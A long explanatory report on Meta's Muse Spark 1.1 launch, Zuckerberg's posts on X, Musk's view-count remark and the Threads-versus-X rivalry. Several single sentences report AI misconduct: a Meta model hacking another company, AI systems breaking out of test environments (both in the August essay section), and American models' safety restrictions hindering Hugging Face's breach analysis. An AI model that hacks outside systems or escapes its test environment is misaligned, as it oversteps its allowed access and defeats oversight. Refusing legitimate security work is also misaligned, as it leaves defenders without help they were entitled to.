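Zuckerberg gave no figures for those margins, and Meta's low price doesn't prove that they are high. Martin Peers wrote in The Information that Meta apparently intended to "spend a fortune subsidizing usage" to take customers from its rivals. If so, $4.25 may be less than it costs Meta to provide the service, and the price doesn't show what OpenAI or Anthropic earns on each token. Siegler was also doubtful, because OpenAI was far from covering its costs. But a company can make a good profit on each request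 and still lose money overall because it spends so much on training the next model.

Meta can afford such a contest. Siegler puts advertising at about 98% of its revenue, and The Decoder puts its annual profit at more than $60 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic depend far more on what customers pay to use their models. The Decoder saw them under pressure from both Meta and Google, which don't need to make money from an API soon, and Chinese developers, whose open-weight models are very cheap.

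Another of Zuckerberg's reasons for spending so much on Meta's own models was that he did not believe AI would become a commodity available from several interchangeable suppliers. He said that Anthropic was keeping its Mythos model largely to itself and releasing a simpler version, and that a company that relied on others for its technology might not be able to get the best of it. Siegler connects this to Zuckerberg's years of dependence on Apple and Google for access to people's phones.

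### The share price

Investors had worried for months about how much Meta was spending on AI, and Axios (2026) presented the paid API as part of an attempt to recover some of that money. Meta's shares rose 6% on Friday 10 July, the day after the launch, and closed at $669.21, according to Financial News' *Meta Platforms posts best weekly gain in more than two years* (2026). They gained 15% over the week, their best weekly gain since early 2024, and were up 1.4% for the year.

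Muse Spark 1.1 can't account for all of the week's rise. The percentages imply that the shares started the week at around $582 and closed at about $631 on Thursday. More than half of the rise therefore came before Friday, and some of it may have come before Zuckerberg posted anything. The general market explains only a little of it, since the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose 0.8% on Thursday. Meta had also released Muse Image that Tuesday, and the shares rose on Friday despite Meta's retreat over the tool's Instagram feature.

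## Musk's replies and the 12 million free views

Musk answered Zuckerberg's announcement the same day. iPhone in Canada reports that he replied with one word, "jinx". 智东西's *Meta新王牌模型爆冲性价比！小扎时隔三年重返X，马斯克火速隔空点评* (2026), a Chinese article published the next day, says he wrote it in the comments under Zuckerberg's post.

Children call out "jinx" when two people say the same thing at once. Musk and Zuckerberg had released cheap models for coding and agentic work, Grok 4.5 and Muse Spark 1.1, within about a day of each other. Brandcom's *Zuckerberg Breaks 3-Year Silence On X, Announces Introduction of AI Meta Model* also quotes Musk as writing "Same time", but doesn't say whether this was part of the same message. It may have been a follow-up, since iPhone in Canada mentions only one word. Musk was using "same time" loosely, as Grok 4.5 had come out a day earlier.

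Musk did not name Grok or defend its price in either phrase, although Zuckerberg had just undercut him on his own network. iPhone in Canada called the week's events a price war. Musk treated them as a funny coincidence, which was perhaps more comfortable for him because his model cost more.

Musk replied under another of Zuckerberg's posts later in July. Zuckerberg was promoting an opinion article he had written for The Wall Street Journal, and he put the link in a reply instead of in the post itself. Many people on X did this because the network had for years shown posts with outside links to fewer people. Straight Arrow's *Even our tech overlords don’t know how X works* reports that Nikita Bier, X's head of product, told Zuckerberg he no longer needed to do it and thanked him for his "attention to this matter". When the investor Paul Graham asked whether X had really stopped penalising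 links, Musk wrote, "We haven't for over a year." Most users seem to have been as surprised by the change as Zuckerberg.

### The remark about 12 million views

Musk's other remark, that the announcement had reached 12 million views "for free", is much less well documented than his "Jinx" joke. iPhone in Canada, Brandcom and 智东西 all report the joke, but none mentions the 12 million figure or gives any view count for the post. Axios, writing later in July about the appeal of X to chief executives, doesn't give one either. The remark's full wording and date are therefore uncertain, as is whether Musk was addressing Zuckerberg, another user or his followers in general.

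Zuckerberg announced the model in three posts, and X counts views separately for each, so it is also unclear whether the 12 million refers to one post or all three. It is most likely the count for the first post, because the first post in a series usually gets far more views than the others, but Musk could have added the counts together.

Twelve million views is plausible for Zuckerberg's first post in three years, given that he is one of the most famous people in the industry. For comparison, on 9 November 2026 Musk posted a short compliment to X's Chinese-speaking users, half in English and half in Chinese slang. It passed 3.5 million views and drew nearly 10,000 replies within the day, according to 金融界's *马斯克中英文混写发帖：“Chinese 𝕏 is 牛逼”！浏览量破350万* (2026).

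It would still be an exceptional number for news about a Meta model. Alexandr Wang often posts about Meta's AI. 凤凰网's *Meta首席AI官连发300条推文，为Muse造势并嘲讽对手* (2026), citing Business Insider, reports that he posted more than 300 times in about two weeks of September, and that each post usually got at least tens of thousands of views. At 40,000 views each, 300 posts would total 12 million views, the number Musk credited to Zuckerberg's announcement.

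An online tracker that groups posts about the same story showed 1.3 million combined views for 54 posts about an hour after it first picked up the news. That averages about 24,000 per post, though one or two popular posts probably accounted for most of the views. The total doesn't contradict Musk's 12 million, because it comes from much earlier and covers a different set of posts. If it included Zuckerberg's own post, that post had at most 1.3 million views at the time and still had to grow at least ninefold to reach Musk's figure.

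### What X counts as a view

The view count under a post on X goes up when the post appears on a user's screen, whether the user was looking for it or just scrolling past. TheWrap's *Trump’s Elon Musk Interview Gets More Than 95 Million Views* warns that almost anything counts as a view under X's own terms.

The 12 million views count displays of Zuckerberg's post, so someone who saw it on a phone and again on a laptop could add two to the total. If the average viewer saw it twice, about six million people saw it. Even if every display had reached a different person, the total would be about 2% of X's users.

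The view count also doesn't measure what people did next. X adds one view whether someone read all three posts and then looked up Meta's prices or moved on before finishing the first line. Likes, replies and reposts, which X displays separately, are somewhat better evidence of interest because they take a little effort. Clicks would be better still for a company selling a product, but Meta hasn't published click figures for this announcement.

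Coverage of Musk's interview with Donald Trump in August 2024 shows how easily views are mistaken for people. X announced that Trump's post of the live conversation had received 73 million views in three hours, and that four million posts about it had received 998 million between them. Musk then wrote that the combined views had reached "~1 billion". The New American reported this under a headline saying that the interview had reached more than a billion people, which is nearly twice as many as use X. The 998 million views average about 250 per post.

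It is also unclear how many of the views came from people, because automated accounts can inflate activity on X. In October 2026, *Eyebrows Raise When Elon Musk's Twitter Engagement Shrivels* (Tangermann and Christian, 2026) asked whether a drop in responses to Musk's posts might be connected to Ukraine's destruction of Russian data centres linked to bot farms. The timing doesn't establish a causal link, and no evidence connects bots with Zuckerberg's announcement, but a raw view count can't rule them out.

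View counts never go down, and most of the growth usually comes in the first day or two. But a post can revive much later if someone with a large following shares it. Benzinga's *Tesla, X, McDonald's Share Their Lore Stories* describes a user with 26,000 followers whose 1 April post passed a billion views after a repost about three months later. Without a date for Musk's remark, nobody can tell whether the post reached 12 million views in a day or in several weeks, or how much higher it went afterwards.

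Zuckerberg made the same announcement on Threads at the same time. Threads also displays view counts, but coverage of the launch has not included a figure for that post. *Facebook tests post view count display* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported three days before the launch that Meta was trying view counts on Facebook too, and that the company had repeatedly called views a more accurate guide to engagement. Meta and Musk agree on that point. *Threads might be bigger than X, says Zuckerberg* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported in September that Zuckerberg said he often posted the same thing to both apps, so he presumably knows which gave him the larger audience. Even his figures would need to be compared with care, because each company decides for itself what counts as a view.

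### How free the views were

There is no indication that Meta paid X to promote the post, so Musk was right that the views were free in the ordinary sense.

Very few people, however, could have got the same result with the same message. Zuckerberg is famous, and he had been away so long that his return was news. One user quoted by 智东西 joked about not having known that he had an X account. Newspapers and websites then wrote about the post, which sent more people to it. Shoshana Winter, chief executive of the agency Converge Marketing, told Inc. that posting on X after three years "guaranteed the news coverage would not be limited to Meta's channels", as Brandcom reports. His second post on X that month could not have the same novelty.

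X's ranking system, which selects posts to show to people who don't follow the author, also contributed to the views. Bier said, according to Axios, that X had begun to give more visibility to people who follow each other and to sort its audience more finely by interest. The second change may well have steered an announcement about an AI model towards people who read about AI, though nobody outside X can measure the effect. X can also limit a post's free reach, as it once did by penalizing links. Zuckerberg was still trying to avoid that penalty more than a year after X had dropped it.

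Musk probably also brought in some of the 12 million views that he later remarked on. He has more followers than anyone else on X, and Benzinga notes that his replies often bring large audiences to other people's posts. By replying "Jinx" to the announcement, he will have shown it to some of his followers and given reporters a second reason to cover it.

What would Zuckerberg have had to pay for them? Advertisers usually pay for displays by the thousand, so the calculation is short:

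value = (views ÷ 1,000) × price per thousand views

Buying 12 million views would cost 12,000 times the price per thousand views. X sells its advertising mainly by auction, so that price varies with the audience and the competition, and there is no standard rate for July 2026.

The closest estimate of what views on X are worth comes from the 2024 American election campaign. *Musk's Political Posts* (2024), by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a group that has often criticised Musk, found that his political posts had received 17.1 billion views since he endorsed Trump that July. It estimated that a campaign would have had to spend $24 million on X advertisements to get as many. At that rate, about $1.40 per thousand views, Zuckerberg's 12 million views would be worth roughly $17,000.

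Prices have probably changed since 2024, and an advertiser trying to reach software developers might pay much more than a political campaign trying to reach everybody. But even at five times the 2024 rate, the views would be worth about $84,000. Meta makes more than $60 billion a year in profit, so it earns that much in less than a minute.

People sometimes also use X's payments to popular account holders for this purpose. In January 2024 MrBeast (Jimmy Donaldson), the most popular creator on YouTube, posted a video on X and published a screenshot of his earnings, which were $263,000 for about 156 million impressions, or $1.68 per thousand. Fortune (2024) compared this with what others earned. Charlie Light, who runs X accounts for businesses, said his clients' posts usually made between $0.03 and $0.10 per thousand views. A creator called Lacy had received $102.57 for 30 million impressions,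 about a third of a cent per thousand.

| Rate used | Price per 1,000 views | 12 million views |
|---|---|---|
| Lacy's payout, reported in 2024 | $0.0034 | $41 |
| Light's clients, low end | $0.03 | $360 |
| Light's clients, high end | $0.10 | $1,200 |
| Advertising price implied by the 2024 campaign estimate | $1.40 | $16,800 |
| MrBeast's payout | $1.68 | $20,160 |

Only the fourth row is an advertising price. The others are payouts from X to creators, so they don't show what an advertiser would have paid X. They are useful here mainly as history and to show how little creators earn per view. Light's clients mostly published written posts, as Zuckerberg did, so their rates are a better match for his announcement than MrBeast's.

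MrBeast's rate looks unusual in any case. Light was certain that X had favoured MrBeast because Musk wanted him to get a good payout, and Fortune reports that other creators felt the same. This is only suspicion, but MrBeast himself called the sum "a bit of a facade", according to a second Fortune (2024) article. The same article says that Musk had asked him directly to post on X, and that he had at first refused because the network could not "fund a fraction" of what his videos cost.

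Musk also got something for free. X makes money by showing advertisements to people who come to read posts, and it needs famous people to write those posts. In 2024 it paid one of them $263,000 for a single video. Zuckerberg posted in 2026 without being paid, and his return drew press coverage.

### A joke or a sales pitch

Most of the evidence that the remark was friendly teasing comes from its context. Musk had greeted the announcement with a playground joke. The two men also had a useful private relationship, despite their public quarrel. In one of the text messages that surfaced in March 2026, Zuckerberg offered to take down content for DOGE, according to Techdirt's *Weeks After Denouncing Government Censorship On Rogan, Zuckerberg Texted Elon Musk* (2026). He sent it weeks after he complained on Joe Rogan's podcast in January 2025 about government pressure on Meta to remove posts.

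Their companies had also started to tease each other. In June 2026, after several rounds of layoffs, Meta's chief technology officer promised staff better office snacks. Bier promptly invited "neglected" Meta employees to apply to X, promised to match or beat any snack budget, and asked engineering candidates to write the word "snacks" in their applications. IT之家's *Meta员工士气低迷之际，马斯克X平台趁机挖人宣称“零食管够”* (2026) reports that the jobs paid between $180,000 and $440,000. Three years earlier, when Meta hired former Twitter employees, Twitter had accused it of misusing trade secrets and threatened to sue.

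A joke about free views would also have had a point, because Meta gets nearly all of its revenue from selling advertising, and its founder was getting publicity from a competitor without paying. The Chinese headline *AI大战升级！小扎罕见现身X打广告，马斯克都笑了* (ITBear科技资讯, 2026) describes Zuckerberg as making a rare appearance on X to advertise, and says that even Musk laughed.

But Musk also had a business reason to publicize the number. SpaceX, which had sold shares to the public in June, reported $367 million in advertising revenue for the second quarter of 2026. That was about a third of the $1.076 billion that Twitter reported in its last quarter of published results in 2022, as MediaPost's *Expletive Not Deleted* (2026) points out. Techdirt's *SpaceX’s Earnings Show Elon Wiped Out Two-Thirds Of Twitter’s Ad Business* (2026) blamed Musk in its headline. MediaPost also blamed him, noting that he had sworn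 at advertisers in 2023. SpaceX didn't publish the new figure until August, but Musk would have known before then that X could use good publicity.

Musk has long advertised X by citing its view counts, as he did after the Trump interview. DT Next's *Meta lies about ad metrics, X better platform for advertisers* reports that he also answered "True" when a follower claimed that X gave advertisers far better returns and that Meta lied about its advertising figures. Meta's own chief executive using X for a major launch was better publicity for the platform than any follower's praise.

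The words "for free" make more sense as a pitch to other chief executives than to advertisers. X wants advertisers to pay, and telling them that 12 million views cost nothing gives them a reason not to. For another chief executive, the words are an invitation to post on X personally and get an audience without a marketing budget. X had some success with chief executives that month. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia published his first post there in July. Nvidia told Axios that he had made the decision himself because he cared about open AI models, but the company was pleased with the response.

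Both readings can be right, because Musk often uses jokes as marketing. Knowing whom he was replying to would help to decide which mattered more. A reply to Zuckerberg would look like more of the banter that began with "Jinx", while a reply to someone asking whether X was still worth using would look much more like a sales pitch.

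## Why Zuckerberg kept posting on X from July to December 2026

Zuckerberg kept posting on X after announcing Muse Spark 1.1. By the end of July, he had replied to other people's posts and promoted an opinion article, according to Axios. His three-part announcement contained more posts than he had previously made since opening the account in 2009.

In September, Zuckerberg gave his own explanation for why he kept posting on X. A stunt to publicise Muse Spark 1.1 could account for his first post in three years, but not for the later ones.

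### The article and the link

On 23 July Meta began an advertising campaign to present itself as optimistic about AI. In its video ad, the company disagreed with "some people" who say AI will leave viewers behind. Axios' *Mark Zuckerberg launches AI optimism campaign* (2026) describes this as a contrast with some of Meta's competitors. Zuckerberg posted about the campaign on Facebook.

Five days later, Zuckerberg made a similar case in The Wall Street Journal, in *The AI Future Is for Everyone* (2026). According to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026), he asked whether a few institutions would control superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) or everyone would have it. He also wrote that he could not understand people who expected AI to "eliminate most jobs and much of humanity's relevance" and wanted to build it anyway.

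The News International's *Zuckerberg's AI media blitz* (2026) places the article in the same week as an open letter and an interview with The New York Times. In the interview, Zuckerberg complained that much of what other laboratories said about AI was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". He was therefore making this argument outside X as well.

Zuckerberg put the link to this article in a reply on X, and Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, publicly corrected him. Straight Arrow dates the post to a Wednesday, which would be 29 July, but it was more likely Tuesday 28 July, the day the article came out. *X Product Head Nikita Bier Confirms Link Penalty Removed* (Kanchwala, 2026) had already described the exchange by 10:36 a.m. on Wednesday in India, which was just after 1 a.m. in New York.

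Only someone who knew X fairly well would have made this mistake. Zuckerberg had posted too rarely to learn the trick from experience, so he or an assistant had probably learned it by reading other people's posts or asking a regular user. Somebody had thought about how to get more people to see the article.

The mistake may have done little harm. Kanchwala recalls that Musk had said a year earlier that a link with little text around it would still spread poorly, while one with a strong description or picture would do better. Zuckerberg had written a note about Meta's plans for AI to go with his link, so by Musk's account he could safely have put it in the post. Some creators said they would keep testing this themselves, because X had changed its ranking several times with little explanation. Hutchinson (2026), in *Head of Product at X steps down*, reported on 6 August that Bier was leaving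 the job after just over a year but would remain an adviser.

### The August essay

On Monday 10 August Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay calling the concentration of power over AI the technology's biggest risk. Chan and Ortutay (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that one of Meta's own models had hacked another company days before, which made the timing awkward. Zuckerberg compared AI to earlier inventions that had frightened people and then left more of them prosperous, healthy and free. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) contrasted that comparison with recent news of AI systems breaking out of their test environments.

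Zuckerberg talked about the essay with Alex Heath, a journalist who runs the newsletter and podcast Sources. *Zuckerberg on his pro-AI manifesto* (Heath, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg spent a month or two on the essay and wrote this long version before the newspaper article. He published it in August because Meta was "very close to having substantially stronger models", and he wanted people to know his values before those models came out.

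Heath thought the most original part was about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better ones. Zuckerberg assumed that every competitive laboratory would have to devote a great deal of computing power to this or fall behind. He wanted Meta and other companies to build enough capacity to keep up and still use the "significant majority" of it for what individual people wanted. He also gave a new committee of Meta's board authority to approve the company's safety criteria for releasing models. Heath points out that Zuckerberg's shares effectively let him choose the board's members.

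Zuckerberg told Heath that he saw the essay partly as a recruiting pitch. Meta most wanted to hire AI researchers, and he later said that many of them were on X. Reports on the essay don't mention whether he posted it there, but he probably did, because he told Heath a month later that he posted the same things on X and Threads.

### What replaced Muse Spark 1.1

Meta also kept releasing products for Zuckerberg to announce. On 8 September it launched an AI agent called Muse. Each user's agent has its own cloud computer and can work around the clock. Zuckerberg wanted something he could give to anyone in his family, whether or not they knew much about technology, according to Sources' *Mark Zuckerberg on Muse, Meta's biggest AI bet yet*. He said he had helped recruit Moxie Marlinspike, the founder of the messaging app Signal, to work on a system that would stop even Meta from seeing what was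 on an agent's computer.

Meta let people use up to 100 million tokens a week for free. At July's price for Muse Spark 1.1, a developer would have paid $125 to send the model that much uncached text, not including the charge for its answers. Zuckerberg planned to recover the cost by taking a small cut of the purchases that agents made and selling a subscription to heavy users. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) reported on 21 October that Muse had passed 10 million accounts.

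Meta also launched Muse Spark 1.2, a coding model, in August, and Heath reports that Meta promised to release its weights within weeks. Muse Spark 1.3 followed soon afterwards. Meta began to offer Muse Spark through OpenRouter, the shared service it had avoided in July, which made it easier for developers to try the model without signing up with Meta.

*Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (Meta, 2026), published on 12 October, describes the two new models as the company's "most capable models to date". By December they had replaced Muse Spark 1.1 at the top of Meta's range. Zuckerberg went further in the company's third-quarter results (Meta, 2026), calling Muse Wonder "our first frontier model", meaning one of the most capable models available anywhere. This implied that Muse Spark 1.1 was not a frontier model, although Axios had called it one in July.

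Zuckerberg promoted both autumn launches in long podcast interviews. He discussed Muse with Heath, and he and Wang discussed Muse Wonder with John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe. In *Muse Wonder* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), Zuckerberg recalls how Meta decided to spend $100 billion or $200 billion before anyone had seen the models, and how he asked Wang whether he was sure it would work. People who build technology companies probably enjoyed that story, though investors might not have. Both podcasts reach much the same audience he said he was looking for on X.

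### Explanations from July

Observers began proposing reasons after Zuckerberg's first post. The marketing executive Shoshana Winter, whom Brandcom quotes from Inc., pointed to guaranteed news coverage. That fits his posting on 9 July very well, but it doesn't explain why he kept replying to people and promoted an article on X.

Axios suggested a more lasting reason, arguing that the largest audience is not always the most important and that communicators care more about the people likely to "influence headlines, markets and policy".

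The effect on headlines is clear, because dozens of outlets covered a post that Zuckerberg could have made on Threads alone. The effect on markets is harder to judge, because Meta's shares could have risen that week for reasons unrelated to X. As for policy, the July article and the August essay were both arguments about who should control AI, so he had reason to want officials and their advisers to read them.

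Axios' other main example was Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. His first post on X shared an open letter, signed by Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies, in favour of open AI models. The subject had become urgent after a breach at Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share models. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with American models, but their safety restrictions hindered this work, so it used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

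Huang said at an event held by Y Combinator, a startup investor, that the matter was so important to him that he "overcame [his] shyness". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and the investor Chamath Palihapitiya were among those who responded warmly to his post. Huang then used X again to promote an Nvidia alliance on open and secure AI.

The comparison is useful because Huang doesn't own a social network, so posting on X could not reflect badly on a product of his own. He also had no public feud with Musk for reporters to cover. He still chose X for a message to the AI industry, and leading figures in the industry answered. But Huang's post was also a first, so some of the attention may have come from its novelty, as it did with Zuckerberg's.

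Some of Musk's critics also use X. French President Emmanuel Macron used it to thank countries for helping to fight wildfires, and New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, uses it to warn people about extreme weather. Axios called sharing a platform with Musk and his views "the price of admission", and noted that users also had to put up with racist and xenophobic posts. Zuckerberg had argued in 2023 that Twitter's unfriendliness was holding it back, but three years later he was evidently willing to tolerate these conditions.

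### Zuckerberg's answer

In the September interview with Heath, Zuckerberg said he used both X and Threads because they had different communities, and that many people in the AI industry whom he wanted to reach were still active on X. Hutchinson quotes him as saying that the aim of social media is to "communicate where people are", and adding, "I post the same things on Threads and X."

Zuckerberg's explanation fits what he did. He announced Muse Spark 1.1 on both networks at once, two months before Heath interviewed him. The model was for developers, and his next known subject on X was AI policy. He also made the inconvenient admission that people he needed were on a competitor's network. However, if he also enjoyed the publicity or wanted to annoy Musk, he was unlikely to say so.

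Zuckerberg's recruiting makes this explanation more convincing. Meta was paying heavily to attract researchers, and if his posts helped persuade even one of them to join, that would matter far more to him than the advertising value of 12 million views.

Zuckerberg also had a reason to keep posting on Threads. American securities rules limit when companies can give important information to some investors before others, but a company can release it on social media if it has told investors which accounts to follow. Meta still listed Zuckerberg's Threads profile for this purpose in its results for the fourth quarter of 2025. Posting the same announcement on Threads puts it on a channel investors already know to watch, although Meta also publishes its main announcements on its newsroom site.

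### How many people use Threads and X

In the same interview, Zuckerberg said Threads was already bigger than X or would be very soon. On 21 October he told investors that Threads had "now overtaken X in monthly actives", meaning people who use an app at least once a month. *Meta's Threads Now Has More Monthly Users Than X* (Ehsan, 2026) points out that Meta published no number to support this.

Meta announced on 16 June that Threads had 500 million monthly users, the last figure before his statement (Murray, 2026, *Threads, el rival de X de Meta, alcanzó los 500 millones*, Forbes México). In the documents for its share sale, SpaceX reported about 550 million users for X as of March but did not define a user, so the total may or may not include people who visit without logging in. X had often claimed 600 million monthly users, so its own figures don't agree.

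Threads could well have passed 550 million monthly users by October. *What's next for Threads* (Heath, 2025) gave it 400 million on 18 December 2025, a gain of 100 million in about six months. At the same pace, it would have had around 570 million on 21 October. But Threads may have reached 400 million before December. If so, it was growing more slowly, and the two networks would have been almost level.

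Outside estimates of daily use add another complication, because many people use X on a computer.

| Measure | Date | Threads | X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users, company figures | December 2025 | 400 million | 520 million |
| Users, latest company figures before October 2026 | June 2026 (Threads), March 2026 (X) | 500 million | about 550 million |
| Daily mobile users, worldwide | October 2025 | 128.2 million | 124.7 million |
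| Daily mobile users, United States | October 2025 | 16.6 million | 21.4 million |
| Daily web users | October 2025 | 7.6 million | 141.7 million |

The mobile and web rows overlap because the same person can use both the app and the website. By these estimates, X still had more daily users overall than Threads in October 2025, although Threads had already passed it on phones. X had at least 141.7 million daily users, even if everyone who used its app also used its website, while Threads had at most 135.8 million, the total if nobody used both.

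Meta's own count of daily Threads users, which Heath put at 150 million in December, is above the highest October total that fits the estimates. Threads may have grown in between, or Meta may count people differently from the firms making the estimates. Differences in counting could easily produce a small lead for either network.

X was also losing users in the European Union, where the law requires very large platforms to publish user figures. Hutchinson reported in September that X had disclosed another decline there. The EU is only part of X's audience, but the decline makes it less likely that X had grown much beyond 550 million. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, told investors in October that the average user's time on Threads had grown by more than 20% in a year, but as Ehsan notes, that doesn't show how many users there are.

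Zuckerberg's claim is plausible but unproven. He had a strong incentive to make it to investors, and a company that clearly wins a comparison usually publishes the number.

### Why the bigger network may not matter

Zuckerberg posts the same thing on X and Threads, so X is useful to him if it reaches people he would otherwise miss, whichever network is larger. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100,000 of the researchers and developers he cares about use X, and that 40,000 of them also see his posts on Threads. Posting on X lets him reach the other 60,000. He would still need X to reach them even if Threads gained another 50 million users who don't work in AI.

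A specialist community may also stay on a network long after most other people have left. A researcher who moves to Threads alone loses touch with the people who discuss new papers and models on X, even if all of them would be happy on Threads once they moved. Journalists who cover AI have the same reason to stay, because they find news and sources on X.

Threads has grown in a way that may not draw such a community. Heath reported in 2025 that its growth still came mainly from Meta's other apps, with Instagram and Facebook feeds showing people Threads posts matched to their interests. This works very well for reaching hundreds of millions of people, but someone who taps on a post about football in their Instagram feed won't necessarily join a discussion about coding models.

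The web figures also support this. X had almost nineteen times as many daily web users as Threads in October 2025. Programmers and many other professionals work at a computer all day, and Ehsan observes that desktop audiences include many professionals, whom advertisers pay more to reach. The evidence is indirect because the estimates don't identify users' jobs.

The industry's use of X is more direct evidence. Meta's AI executives, including Wang, used X to answer critics and promote their models, and Altman and others answered Huang there. But these are well-known executives and investors, and ordinary researchers may behave differently. A survey of where researchers read and post would be stronger evidence.

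### Was it an admission about Threads?

Zuckerberg's posting on X can partly be held against him. Meta launched Threads in 2023 to replace Twitter, and he said at the time that Twitter had had its chance. Connor Hayes, who runs Threads, told Heath in 2025 that he wanted it to be where people go online to discuss current events. AI was among the biggest subjects in the world in 2026. If Zuckerberg had to use X to talk to the people who build AI, Threads was not yet where they went for that discussion.

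His defenders could reply that posting in two places is ordinary practice, since most companies publish their news wherever they expect customers to see it. Zuckerberg did not send his readers to X or stop using Threads. Threads also kept growing after he came back to X, and he soon told investors that it was ahead. On that view, his posts on X showed confidence, because he no longer had to worry that they would help a struggling competitor.

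The criticism is still right about the AI industry. Zuckerberg said that many of the people he wanted to reach were on X, and he would have had much less reason to go there if they had also been reading him on Threads. But this doesn't show that Threads had failed with everyone else. Meta makes its money from advertising to very large audiences, so the hundreds of millions of ordinary people who use Threads matter more to its business than AI researchers' preference for X.
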